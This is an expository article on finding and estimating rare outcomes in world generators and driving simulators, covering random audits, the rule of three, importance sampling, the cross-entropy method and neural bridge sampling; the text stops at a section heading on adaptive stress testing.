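# Searching World Generators for Rare Worlds: Importance Sampling and Adaptive Stress Testing

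## World generators, random audits and importance sampling

A world generator is a learned model that turns a prompt and random numbers into an environment where a person or an AI agent can act. The prompt may be a sentence, a picture or both. The random numbers change from run to run, so one prompt yields many different worlds, and some kinds of world are very rare. If a kind appears once in 100,000 worlds, an inspector who looks at a thousand worlds has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while an agent that trains in ten million will meet it about a hundred times.

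A *tail world* is a generated world of a stated kind that appears very rarely in ordinary use. The name refers to the tails, or thin ends, of a probability distribution. There are two ways to look for tail worlds. In a *random audit*, an inspector draws worlds as they would be drawn in ordinary use and counts the tail worlds among them. In a *targeted search*, a searcher chooses prompts, random numbers or events to make tail worlds appear more often.

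Most methods of targeted search come from engineers who test aircraft systems and self-driving cars and want to find crashes in a simulator before they happen in reality. With importance sampling, they sample failures more often than they would naturally occur, then correct the count for this bias. With adaptive stress testing, they look for the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. Importance sampling is much older. Physicists used forerunners of it in 1949 to calculate how particles pass through matter.

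### Genie 4

Google DeepMind announced the world generator Genie 4 in late October 2026. The sample prompts on Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page range from a single line about a crane walking across snow to several paragraphs on lenses, lighting and what must never appear in the frame. Many describe an environment and a character separately, such as a sunlit courtyard with a stone plinth and then the watermelon that rests on it. Some attach a reference image and tell the model to use it as the exact first frame. Once the world is running, the user can move through it and type further instructions that add characters, move the camera, change the weather or set off an event.

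At Genie 4's launch, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, breaks a complicated instruction into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user intervenes. The full prompt of a session is therefore a sequence of texts, some of which may have been written by another model rather than the user.

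At first, only testers selected by Google could use Genie 4. On 18 November 2026, Google opened it to eligible subscribers of Google AI Ultra, one of its paid plans (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Wider access makes random audits by outsiders possible, at least in principle. It helps less with targeted search, because a searcher with only a text box can choose the prompts but can't control the random numbers.

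Google DeepMind acknowledges several limits. Visual details and whole objects can shift or vanish, more noticeably in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around. The model still struggles with interactions among several independent agents, reproduces real places imperfectly, and often produces legible text only when the prompt contains it. The sound also needs work. A session lasts a few minutes. Gangwar says a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3, the previous version.

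Two of these limits matter for auditing the model. Because sessions are short, an auditor can count each session as one world. Drift makes the counting harder because some strange worlds are merely broken. If a door disappears while the user is facing away, someone has to decide whether that world is the kind the audit is looking for. The *judge* is the program, model or person that decides this.

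Google DeepMind also proposes using the worlds to teach new skills to agents such as SIMA, which follows instructions in three-dimensional games, and is trying them out for robotics. Before the preview, it ran internal safety evaluations meant to prevent harmful or malicious content, but it does not report how many worlds it inspected. As the arithmetic below will show, that number determines how much evidence a clean result provides.

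### A world as prompt plus noise

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version as an autoregressive latent diffusion model. The model produces each frame from the frames before it ("autoregressive") and the player's latest key press. It works on a compressed form of the pictures ("latent"), and makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps ("diffusion"). Chance enters through this noise. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, an interview from May 2026, Parker-Holder compared Genie to a language model more than to a classic video model, because a classic video model produces the whole clip at once.

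Frame-by-frame generation has an odd consequence, which Starling Lab (2026) noticed in Genie 3: places that the user never visits or looks at never come into existence. A generated world thus depends on what the agent does in it as well as on the prompt. The simplest remedy is to fix the agent and to count any random choices it makes among the random numbers of the run. Write c for the prompt, including any instructions typed along the way, and z for all the random numbers together. The world is then a function of the two:

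W = g(c, z)

The *base distribution* is the probability distribution over the pairs (c, z) in ordinary use of the generator. Programmers choose the distribution of the noise, usually independent normal random numbers, and can write down its formula. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of prompts, because it depends on what users type. An auditor may avoid this difficulty by fixing one prompt and asking how often it leads to a given kind of world. Finding how often that kind appears across everything users request requires an estimate of what they request.

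Let A be the set of pairs (c, z) whose worlds the judge accepts as the kind sought. The probability of A under the base distribution is p, and the worlds in A are tail worlds if p is very small. Whether a world is rare therefore depends on the base distribution. For example, a ghost is unsurprising if the user has asked for a haunted house. The Genie 2 outtakes shown by Parker-Holder and colleagues include a clip in which a ghost appears in a garden while the player takes no action. The clip proves that the function g can put a ghost in a garden, but one clip is not enough to determine whether this happens once in twenty runs or once in twenty million.

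### What a random audit can establish

A random audit misses an event of probability p on each draw with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the chance of missing it on all N draws is

P(no hits in N draws) = (1 − p)^N

For an event that occurs once in 10,000 worlds, an audit of 1,000 worlds misses it about 90% of the time. The chance of a miss is still 37% with 10,000 worlds, and reducing it to 5% takes 30,000.

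The same formula also gives an upper bound on p when an audit finds nothing. At 95% confidence, the bound is the largest p that would still give an empty result at least 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05. For small p the left side is close to e^(−pN), so pN is about −ln 0.05, or 2.996, and the bound is very nearly 3/N. A thousand worlds without a hit therefore rule out rates above 3 in 1,000 at that confidence level, but not lower rates.

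Drug safety researchers call this bound the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. Only the constant changes with the confidence level, and at 99% the bound is about 4.6/N. The true rate may be anywhere below the bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that people can overestimate the frequency of an event they have never observed if they treat 3/N as its actual frequency.

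*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before treating zero observed events as evidence of safety. For a generator, the detection method is the judge. If the judge detects only half of the tail worlds it is shown, the rate of detected hits is p/2, and the bound on p doubles to 6/N. An inspector who watches only ten seconds of a two-minute session has a similar and probably worse problem.

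To measure p rather than just bound it, an auditor needs hits. The share of hits in N draws has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing this by p gives the relative error, which is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of hits. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 hits, or about 100/p draws. For the one-in-10,000 event, that is about a million worlds, and the judge has to evaluate all of them even though nearly all will be misses.

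A random audit takes a lot of work, but it has two advantages that no targeted search shares. The auditor needs only to be able to sample from the base distribution, without having a formula for it. The auditor also does not need to know in advance what to look for, because an attentive person who watches a thousand ordinary sessions may notice a kind of problem that nobody had thought to specify.

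### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets the searcher draw from a different distribution, the *proposal distribution*, and still estimate p under the base distribution. Suppose one user in a thousand asks for a harbour at night, and the searcher suspects that this prompt produces the tail world. The searcher uses it for half of all draws and takes the other half from the remaining prompts in their usual proportions. The harbour prompt now comes up 500 times as often as it does among users, so the searcher counts each harbour world as 1/500 of a world and each other world as about two.

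Each of these corrections is an *importance weight*, the sample's probability under the base distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. Suppose the searcher draws 10,000 worlds and finds 50 tail worlds among the 5,000 harbours and none among the rest. The raw hit rate is 1 in 200. Each hit has a weight of 0.002, so the weighted estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, finding no hits in the other 5,000 worlds is still consistent with a rate of up to 6 in 10,000 among non-harbour prompts, sixty times the estimate.

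In general, let x stand for everything that determines a world, f(x) for its probability density under the base distribution and q(x) for its density under the proposal. Let h(x) be 1 if x lies in the event A and 0 if it does not. The probability of the event is the sum, or integral, of the base density over A. Multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing:

p = ∫ h(x) f(x) dx = ∫ h(x) · (f(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx

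The last expression is an average over draws from q of the quantity h(x)w(x), where w(x) = f(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. The searcher therefore draws x₁ to x_N from the proposal and computes

estimate of p = (1/N) · (h(x₁)w(x₁) + … + h(x_N)w(x_N))

Each term has expected value p, by the identity above, so their average does too. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole procedure it is neither too high nor too low on average, whatever the proposal.

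The identity divides by q(x), so the proposal must give some probability to every part of the event that the base distribution can reach. The proposal can be zero outside the event, since draws there contribute nothing to the estimate. If q is zero on some reachable part of the event, the searcher never draws from that part, no weight can make up for the omission, and the estimate is too low on average.

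Being right on average is of little use if single estimates scatter widely. The variance of the estimate is (1/N) times the difference between the average of h(x)w(x)² under the proposal and p². It shrinks as the terms become more alike, and one proposal makes them identical:

q*(x) = h(x)f(x)/p

The ideal proposal is the base distribution restricted to the event and rescaled to total 1. Every draw from it is a hit with weight exactly p, so a single draw gives the right answer with zero variance. However, its formula contains p, the number the searcher is trying to find. The ideal proposal is still a useful target, and some methods, such as the cross-entropy method, move a workable proposal towards it over several rounds of trial draws.

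### A normal tail, worked through

Suppose the "world" is a single number drawn from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the tail event is that the number exceeds 4. The probability of this event is known to be about 3.2 in 100,000. By the rule above, a random audit needs about 3.2 million draws to estimate it with a relative error of 10%.

If the proposal is a normal distribution with the same spread, centred at 4, half of the draws exceed 4. The weight of a draw is the original density divided by the proposal density, which simplifies to w(x) = e^(8 − 4x). A draw at 4 has a weight of about 0.00034, and a draw at 5 about 0.000006. The estimate is the sum of the weights of all draws above 4, divided by N.

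The variance formula gives the number of draws required. Under this proposal, the average of h(x)w(x)² is e^16 times the probability that a standard normal number exceeds 8. That product is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, or 5.5p², and subtracting p² leaves a variance of about 4.5p² for each draw. A relative error of 0.1 therefore requires N to be about 4.5/0.01, or 450, which is 7,000 times fewer draws than the random audit needs. If each draw were a two-minute session with a world generator, the random audit would take about twelve years and the steered one fifteen hours.

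Owen (2018) writes in his lecture slides, *Monte Carlo*, that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but can also give infinite variance. Moving the centre of the proposal can create or eliminate the gain.

| Centre of the proposal | Share of draws above 4 | Draws needed for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random audit) | 0.003% | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5,300 |
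| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 6 | 97.7% | 3,200 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 1.1 million |
| 10 | almost 100% | 21 billion |

The hit rate rises all the way down the table, but the estimate gets worse once the centre passes 4, and with the centre at 10 it is worse than with no steering at all. Under the original distribution, most numbers above 4 are only just above it. A proposal centred at 10 rarely produces those numbers, and its usual draws have weights near 10⁻²². A typical run would return an estimate far below the true value, and occasionally an enormous weight would pull the long-run average back up.

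The proposal's spread also matters. With a standard deviation of one half around 4, its density falls so quickly that the weights grow without limit far out in the tail, and the variance is infinite. In this simple example, however, most runs would never draw a number far enough out to be affected. Breaking the coverage condition does more harm. Suppose the searcher draws evenly from the numbers between 5 and 6. Every draw is a hit and the calculation runs smoothly, but the answer is about 110 times too low because the searcher never samples the stretch from 4 to 5, which holds about 99% of the event's probability.

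Since hit rates mislead, practitioners watch the weights. The usual summary is the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is N if all N weights are equal, and it approaches 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. For example, ten draws, nine with weight 0.1 and one with weight 9.1, have an effective size of about 1.2, so the estimate is based on little more than one draw. The formula is a rule of thumb derived using several approximations. Because it uses only the draws in hand, it cannot be used to detect a region that the proposal has missed.

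The effective sample size also depends on which weights are used to compute it. In the normal example, about 225 of the 450 draws are hits, and their weights give an effective sample size of about 82. Including all 450 draws would reduce it to a handful, because a stray draw at 1 weighs some 160,000 times as much as a draw at 4. Both figures are correct, since the sample is good for studying numbers above 4 but nearly worthless for studying the standard normal distribution as a whole.

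### Three aims of a search

A searcher may want any tail world, the most likely tail world, or the probability of tail worlds. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso et al., 2020) separates the corresponding aims in engineering, where the rare event is a failure of the *system under test*, meaning the aircraft system, driver or agent being tested. "Black-box" means that the engineers feed inputs to the system and observe what it does, without using knowledge of its internals. *Falsification* looks for any failure. *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failure to which a model of the disturbances assigns the highest probability. *Failure probability estimation* estimates how likely a failure is, and importance sampling is one way to do it.

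In the normal example, 9.3 satisfies the first aim because it exceeds 4. The proposal centred at 10 readily produces such numbers, even though it is useless for estimation. The answer to the second aim is 4, the edge of the event, where the density is highest within the event. The answer to the third is a probability of 3.2 in 100,000.

None of these answers can replace another. Knowing the most likely example of an event isn't enough to find the event's probability, which also depends on how much of the distribution lies around that example. If the event changes from "above 4" to "between 4 and 4.01", the most likely example is still 4, but the probability falls from 32 in a million to about 1.3 in a million.

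Researchers disagree somewhat over which aim deserves the effort. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) presents estimation as including the other aims, because modeling the whole distribution of failures also reveals individual failures and allows the most likely ones to be identified. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticizes falsification for tending to settle on a single failure, often the most likely or most severe, and leaving the rest of the space unexplored.

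Both points are fair, but they overlook that estimation requires more information than falsification. Falsification needs only a generator and a judge. An estimate also needs the weights, which depend on the base probability of everything drawn. When the search steers the noise of a world generator, these probabilities are available in principle because the noise has a known formula. When it steers the prompts, the searcher may quickly find a convincing tail world but be unable to say how rare it is until somebody measures how often ordinary users write prompts of that sort.

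## Estimating crash rates in driving simulators with the cross-entropy method

Engineers who test self-driving cars have a record of ordinary use, which people searching over prompts usually lack. The engineers can fit a probability distribution to video recordings of how people drive on real highways, which gives them the base probabilities that importance weights require. They still have to find a good proposal distribution without knowing in advance what kind of traffic will make the car crash.

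### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds a proposal distribution through repeated trials. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005) trace it in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* to an algorithm that their co-author Reuven Rubinstein published in 1997 for estimating the probability of rare events in random networks.

The searcher first picks a family of proposals that differ only in some adjustable numbers, written v. One such family is all normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The searcher also needs a score that measures how close each run came to the rare event, and a target score at which the event begins. The search then goes as follows.

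1. Draw N runs, in the first round from the base distribution and in later rounds from the latest proposal.
2. Rank the runs by score and set a temporary threshold at the score that the top 10% reach. If that is beyond the target, use the target instead.
3. Keep the runs above the threshold, and give each one its importance weight relative to the base distribution.
4. Find the member of the family that makes the kept runs most probable, counting each run in proportion to its weight. This is the next proposal.
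5. Repeat until the threshold reaches the target. Then draw a fresh sample from the last proposal and compute the weighted estimate of p.

The method uses temporary thresholds because a first round of 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain no example of a one-in-a-million event, leaving no examples for refitting the sampling distribution. To apply these thresholds, a judge has to determine which of two runs came closer to the event even when neither produced it, so a yes-or-no verdict isn't enough.

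Step 4 is a weighted form of maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a distribution to data. It moves the proposal towards the ideal one, q*(x) = h(x)f(x)/p, which is the base distribution restricted to the event. The mismatch between q* and a member q(x; v) of the family is measurable by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Rubinstein's school also calls the cross-entropy:

D(v) = ∫ q*(x) ln(q*(x)/q(x; v)) dx

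It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The logarithm splits into ln q*(x), which doesn't involve v, and −ln q(x; v). Making D small is therefore the same as making ∫ q*(x) ln q(x; v) dx large. Substituting the formula for q* puts a factor 1/p in front of the integral, and a constant factor has no influence on which v is best. The searcher can thus aim at the ideal proposal without knowing p, by maximising

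∫ h(x) f(x) ln q(x; v) dx ≈ (1/N) · (h(x₁)w(x₁) ln q(x₁; v) + … + h(x_N)w(x_N) ln q(x_N; v))

The right-hand side is the weighted log-likelihood of the kept runs. For normal proposals with a fixed spread, it is largest when the centre is the weighted mean of those runs.

One could instead choose v to minimise the variance of the final estimate, which is what the searcher cares about. De Boer and colleagues prefer cross-entropy because minimising it often gives a formula for v, whereas minimising variance needs a complicated numerical optimisation. Little accuracy seems to be lost, since Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein found that the two approaches tend to give the same v as the event becomes rarer.

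### The normal tail again

In the earlier example, the event was that a standard normal number exceeds 4. The score is the number itself, and the searcher refits only the centre. With very large rounds, the search takes these steps:

| Round | Centre of the proposal | Threshold | Refitted centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 | 4.23 |

In the third round, the top 10% of draws lie above 4.60, which is past the target, so the threshold stops at 4. The final centre of 4.23 is the mean of a standard normal number known to exceed 4. The estimate's variance is lowest with a centre of about 4.12, but with either centre, an estimate with a relative error of 10% takes about 450 draws.

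Finding the centre takes three rounds of 1,000 draws, compared with 450 for the final sample that uses it. The total of 3,450 draws is still about 900 times fewer than a random audit needs. If each draw were a two-minute session of a world generator, the search alone would take 100 hours.

If the searcher also refits the standard deviation, it falls to about 0.22, because the sampled numbers above 4 are mostly close to 4. A proposal that narrow gives the estimate an infinite variance, as a standard deviation of one half did earlier.

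De Boer and colleagues work through a case with more dimensions. Five links of random length connect two points in a network, and the rare event is that the shortest route is longer than 2. Five rounds of 1,000 draws raised the average lengths of the links that matter for this event, the first two, from 0.25 and 0.4 to 1.69 and 1.90, and left the third almost unchanged. A final sample of 100,000 draws gave an estimated probability of 1.34 in 100,000, with a relative error of 3%. Ordinary sampling needed 100 million draws and about 2,000 times the computing time to reach the same precision.

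### Six cars on Interstate 80

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to entire driving systems. Its photorealistic simulator recreates about 2 km of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. The system under test controls one of six cars on the road.

They tested two systems. The first relies mainly on lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and learned to drive by imitation. The second steers with a neural network that processes the simulator's camera images, and it uses lidar to control the throttle. In both cases the search needs only the outcome of each run.

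The base distribution came partly from recordings that the US Department of Transportation made on the same stretch of road. O'Kelly and colleagues trained neural networks to drive like the people recorded, using generative adversarial imitation learning. One network produces driving commands, and a second learns to distinguish them from recorded human driving. The first trains until the second can no longer reliably tell the difference. They trained several drivers this way and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 numbers in the last layer of the network. Each draw from this distribution gives the surrounding traffic a slightly different, roughly human way of driving.

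The other parameters were the starting conditions. Cars began within a 40-metre window, up to 25 cm from the middle of the lane and up to 3.6 degrees off straight, at 10 to 20 metres per second. The researchers assumed bell-shaped distributions for these conditions instead of learning them, so their calculated probabilities depend on that assumption as well as on the recordings.

The search could change the shape of the starting distributions within limits, and could shift the average of each of the 404 network numbers by at most 0.01. These limits kept the traffic plausible. They also kept the importance weights manageable, since each weight is a product of more than 400 ratios and can easily become extremely large or small. However, the limits also prevent the search from getting very near the ideal proposal.

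The danger score was the smallest *time to collision* in a run, which is the time until two vehicles would meet if both kept their speed and direction. It was measured from the centre of the tested car to the edge of the other vehicle. Sideswipes bring the other vehicle closer to that centre than front or rear collisions do, so the runs scored as most dangerous included many sideswipes. A low score did not always mean a crash. The videos that accompany the work include two runs with a minimum of 0.23, one with a crash and one without.

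For the lidar system, O'Kelly and colleagues compared the weighted estimates with those from ordinary samples of two sizes. The table gives events per million runs, with standard errors.

| Time to collision at most | Ordinary, 1.3 million runs | Ordinary, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
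| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

At a threshold of 0.20, which occurs about once in 540 runs, the search does no better than ordinary sampling. At 0.15 it halves the standard error, which would take more than four times as many runs with ordinary sampling. Across their experiments, O'Kelly and colleagues found that the learned proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary sampling, with the largest gains for the rarest events. The increase reached 18 times for the camera system. Under the learned proposals, other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

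The figure of 2 to 20 does not count the runs used in the search. The lidar system's search took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, five times as many runs as the final sample. If the researchers had used all 600,000 runs for ordinary sampling, the standard error at 0.14 would have been about 4.6 per million instead of 8.9. Runs with the camera system took about 15 times as long, so the researchers limited its search to 20 rounds of 1,000. A learned proposal is most useful when the engineer can reuse it or when the event is much rarer than these.

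The weighted estimates are also lower than the best ordinary ones at three of the four thresholds in the table, and at all four reported for the camera system. At one of those four, the weighted estimate was 190 ± 31 per million and the ordinary one was 432 ± 90. The thresholds overlap, so these comparisons are not independent, and some of the gaps are well within chance. But a proposal tuned to the rarest events may seldom sample the regions where milder ones happen, and we would then expect the estimate to be too low.

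### Traffic that attacks at chosen moments

A 20-fold speed-up is small given how rare real crashes are. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) achieved a speed-up of about 2,000-fold by controlling much less of the simulation.

In the simulator, each surrounding vehicle chooses among 33 manoeuvres every tenth of a second: a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations. A traffic model built from large sets of driving records gives the natural probability of each. Most vehicles follow these probabilities all the time. At a critical moment, a formula based on the danger of a crash selects one vehicle and one hostile manoeuvre, and a neural network sets the probability that the vehicle carries it out.

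The importance weight of a run is a product of ratios, one for each time step. Each ratio is the natural probability of what the traffic did divided by its probability in the steered simulation. Suppose a driver would naturally cut in at some moment once in 10,000 times, and the network raises this to once in ten. If the driver cuts in, the ratio for that step is 0.001. When the network leaves the natural probabilities unchanged, the ratio is exactly 1, however many vehicles are on the road, so the weights don't vary too widely even in a space with thousands of dimensions.

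Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning. The reward is zero for a run without a crash and, for a run with one, minus the product of two importance weights, one calculated for the network in training and the other for the policy that generated the run. The average of that product equals the average of h(x)w(x)² under the network's proposal, which is the part of the variance formula that depends on the proposal. The network is therefore trained to make the final estimate precise. Rewarding each crash would have produced many crashes but possibly a poor estimate.

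Almost every moment on a highway is uneventful, and learning from all of them obscures the few useful signals. The researchers therefore dropped the moments at which no manoeuvre by the traffic would much affect the chance of a crash, and joined the remaining ones together. The "dense" in the title refers to this step, which removed 99.78% of the time steps in the basic two-lane test. The researchers proved that, if the dropped moments make no difference at all, the training updates to the network remain correct on average and vary less.

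They had another problem when the network trained on runs it had generated itself. If it stopped producing some kind of crash, that crash disappeared from the training data and the variance appeared to fall. In their experiment, the crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting estimates were too low. They therefore generated the training runs with a fixed policy that attempts the hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments.

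The basic test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. Feng and colleagues measured how many runs it took for the margin of error to fall to 30% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation needed 190 million runs, and steered simulation needed an average of 91,000, or 2,100 times fewer. The ratio was between 940 and 2,300 for longer drives and three lanes, and about 2,400 at a simulated roundabout in Germany. It was still around 1,000 when they tested a second driving model in the same steered traffic without retraining the network.

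The car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs in steered traffic, compared with 1.58 of every 10 million in ordinary traffic. Crashes became 20,000 times as common, but the number of runs needed fell only by a factor of roughly 2,000. Because steered crashes have unequal weights, it takes about 290 of them to reach the required precision, compared with about 30 ordinary crashes.

After weighting, the crash rate from the steered runs agreed with the rate from ordinary runs, both overall and for each type of crash. This is good evidence that the method has no gross error, but the check is only as precise as the ordinary sample. The 234 million ordinary runs contained about 37 crashes, so their estimate of the overall rate is uncertain by about 16% either way. The comparison by type is less precise because some types had only a handful of crashes.

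The researchers also drove a real car, a Lincoln with open-source driving software, among virtual vehicles on two test tracks in Michigan. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, whereas ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million. This reduced the number of tests by a factor of about 100,000, but it relied on simplified traffic models. The full models would have required some 10,000 laps.

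All these figures are rates under a model of traffic, and ordinary driving records contain few crashes, so they are little help in checking how often the model should produce them. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a crash-rate test that adjusts the model to address this. The test assigns a probability to each kind of human error, uses studies of real accidents to link errors to types of crash, and looks for the error probabilities that bring the simulated frequency of each crash type closest to the real statistics. The calculation assumes that the number of crashes an error causes is proportional to the error's probability. This holds only for small changes, so the test adjusts the probabilities over several rounds.

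### When failures have several causes

The cross-entropy method can fail when the rare event has several *failure modes*, which are clusters of failures that share a cause or a region of the input space. Suppose the event in the normal example is a number above 4 or below −4, so the score is the distance from zero. In the first round the searcher keeps draws from both ends. Their mean is about zero, so the centre doesn't move and the search stalls.

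Refitting the spread helps here because the proposal can widen until it reaches both ends. It settles at a standard deviation of 4.23, which wastes about two thirds of the draws in the gap between them. An estimate with a relative error of 10% then takes about 1,750 draws, whereas a mixture of two normal distributions, centred at 4.23 and −4.23, would need 450. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes the same waste of draws between two failure modes.

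If both parts of the mixture end up on the positive side, the searcher will almost never draw a number below −4. The estimate will then come out at half the true probability, even though the weights look normal.

The divergence D is infinite for any proposal that gives zero probability to part of the event, so it should prevent this. But the searcher calculates D only from existing runs, and a region without runs adds nothing to the sum. Once the proposal has drifted away from a failure mode, later rounds contain no runs from it. De Boer and colleagues describe a similar problem in the optimisation version of the method, where a probability that reaches 0 or 1 often stays there forever. They address it by moving only part of the way to each refitted value.

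*Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models* (2023) shows this in repeated estimates for a small network with three failure modes, each with a probability of about 8.5 in 10,000. The estimates from an improved cross-entropy method fell into three groups, depending on whether the final proposal had lost none, one or two of the modes. When a mode was lost, the estimate was too low if the run drew no samples from it, and far too high if the run happened to draw one, because that sample had an enormous weight. Adding a prior, which keeps the fitted probabilities away from zero, preserved all three modes in most of 500 runs.

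More flexible proposals do not reliably solve the problem. In *An Explicit Cross Entropy Scheme for Mixtures* (2013), the parts of a mixture tend to collapse together if they start with only small random differences. The search therefore needs a better starting point, which is found by first solving less extreme versions of the problem. In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) tested an improved cross-entropy method on a problem with three failure regions, one of them easy to miss. At the most extreme threshold, the average of 50 estimates was off by 24% with three parts in the mixture and by 31% with six.

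The 50 estimates with three parts were wrong, but they varied by only 7% around their average. This agreement should worry a searcher, because anyone who repeated the procedure a few times would have thought the result was reliable.

Gao and Karniadakis start with 20 parts and remove those they don't need. They also draw the first samples from a distribution with heavy tails, which often produces extreme values, and phase it out as the search narrows. The error on the same problem fell to 8%, though the scatter rose to 15%.

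### Neural bridge sampling

In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) represent the proposal distribution with a population of simulated runs, which can occupy several regions at once. They object that methods like cross-entropy assume a simple family of distributions for the proposal and then improve it by heuristic steps.

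The population moves through a series of distributions between the base distribution and the ideal proposal. Each multiplies the base density of a run by e^(−βd), where d is how far the run falls short of the danger threshold, or zero if the run reaches the threshold. At β = 0 this is the base distribution. As β grows, the probability of safe runs shrinks toward zero and the distribution approaches the ideal proposal. Splitting also works in stages, but uses hard cut-offs instead of gradual weights.

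At each stage, the algorithm copies runs in proportion to their new weights, so dangerous runs become more common. It then moves every run by a series of small random steps. The steps follow the gradient of the danger score, the direction in which danger rises fastest, but they also take the base distribution into account, so runs don't simply move to the nearest crash. Finally, the algorithm compares the populations before and after the stage to estimate the ratio between the total weights of the two distributions. The estimate of p is the product of these ratios and a final correction for runs that are still safe.

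The comparison works well only if neighbouring distributions overlap. To increase the overlap, Sinha and colleagues train a normalizing flow at each stage. The flow is an invertible neural network that reshapes the population into something close to a standard normal distribution. This is the "neural" part of the method, and the training needs no extra simulations.

In their analysis, the advantage of neural bridge sampling grows as events get rarer. For a given precision, ordinary sampling needs computation proportional to 1/p, while neural bridge sampling needs computation proportional to (ln p)². The advantage is therefore proportional to 1/(p(ln p)²), which is 250 times larger for a one-in-a-million event than for a one-in-a-thousand event. For common events, the overhead outweighs the benefit. In a simple test problem, ordinary sampling was more efficient for probabilities above about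 one in a thousand.

Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator calls, and repeated each test ten times. The table shows the typical relative error, calculated as the square root of the mean-square error they report.

| System under test | Failure probability | Ordinary sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1.6 in 100,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
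| Rocket 1 | 2.3 in 100,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 24 in 100,000 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing agent 1 | about 2.5 in 100,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing agent 2 | about 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

In the mountain car problem, a simulated car has to climb out of a valley. Engineers had proved that its controller always reaches the required score when the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the controller sometimes fell short of that score. The failures form a thin, twisted region, where splitting did worse than ordinary sampling.

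The rockets have to land within 15 metres of a target in gusty wind, which is described by 100 numbers. The two racing agents drive on randomly generated tracks. The first fails more than twice as often as the second and has two distinct failure modes rather than one, but an engineer who looked only at their average scores, 903 and 899, would have had no reason to choose between them.

These results are impressive, but they don't show whether the method fixes the cross-entropy method's main fault. Sinha and colleagues compared it with ordinary sampling, splitting and a version without the neural network, but not with the cross-entropy method. Their guarantees assume a large population whose random steps have had time to explore thoroughly. If no run has come near a failure mode, the method has no runs there to copy. It also needs gradients, or a second model to approximate them, as in the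 racing test.

Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already use similar staged methods to test driving systems. The main limitation they named was the number of dimensions in the scenarios.

### Checking an estimate with a random audit

In most of these experiments, the right answer came from a very large ordinary sample, such as the 50 million simulations Sinha and colleagues ran for the rockets. Sampling on that scale is often impossible outside research. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports searches that found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary sampling found none.

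An audit that finds no failures can show that an estimate is too high but not that it is too low, which is the error a missed failure mode usually causes. By the rule of three, a million clean runs put the failure rate below 3 in a million at 95% confidence, so they would cast doubt on a weighted estimate of 10 in a million. They would not cast doubt on an estimate of one in a billion, even if the search had missed the failure mode responsible for nearly all the danger.

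The searcher can check the estimate better by relaxing the threshold until ordinary sampling produces some hits, then comparing the cross-entropy and ordinary sampling estimates there, as O'Kelly and colleagues did at thresholds of 0.19 and 0.20. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because a failure mode can become easier to miss as the threshold tightens. In Gao and Karniadakis's three-region problem, the error of the improved cross-entropy method with three parts grew at every step, from 2% at the mildest threshold to 24% at the most extreme.

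## Adaptive stress testing of aircraft and cars

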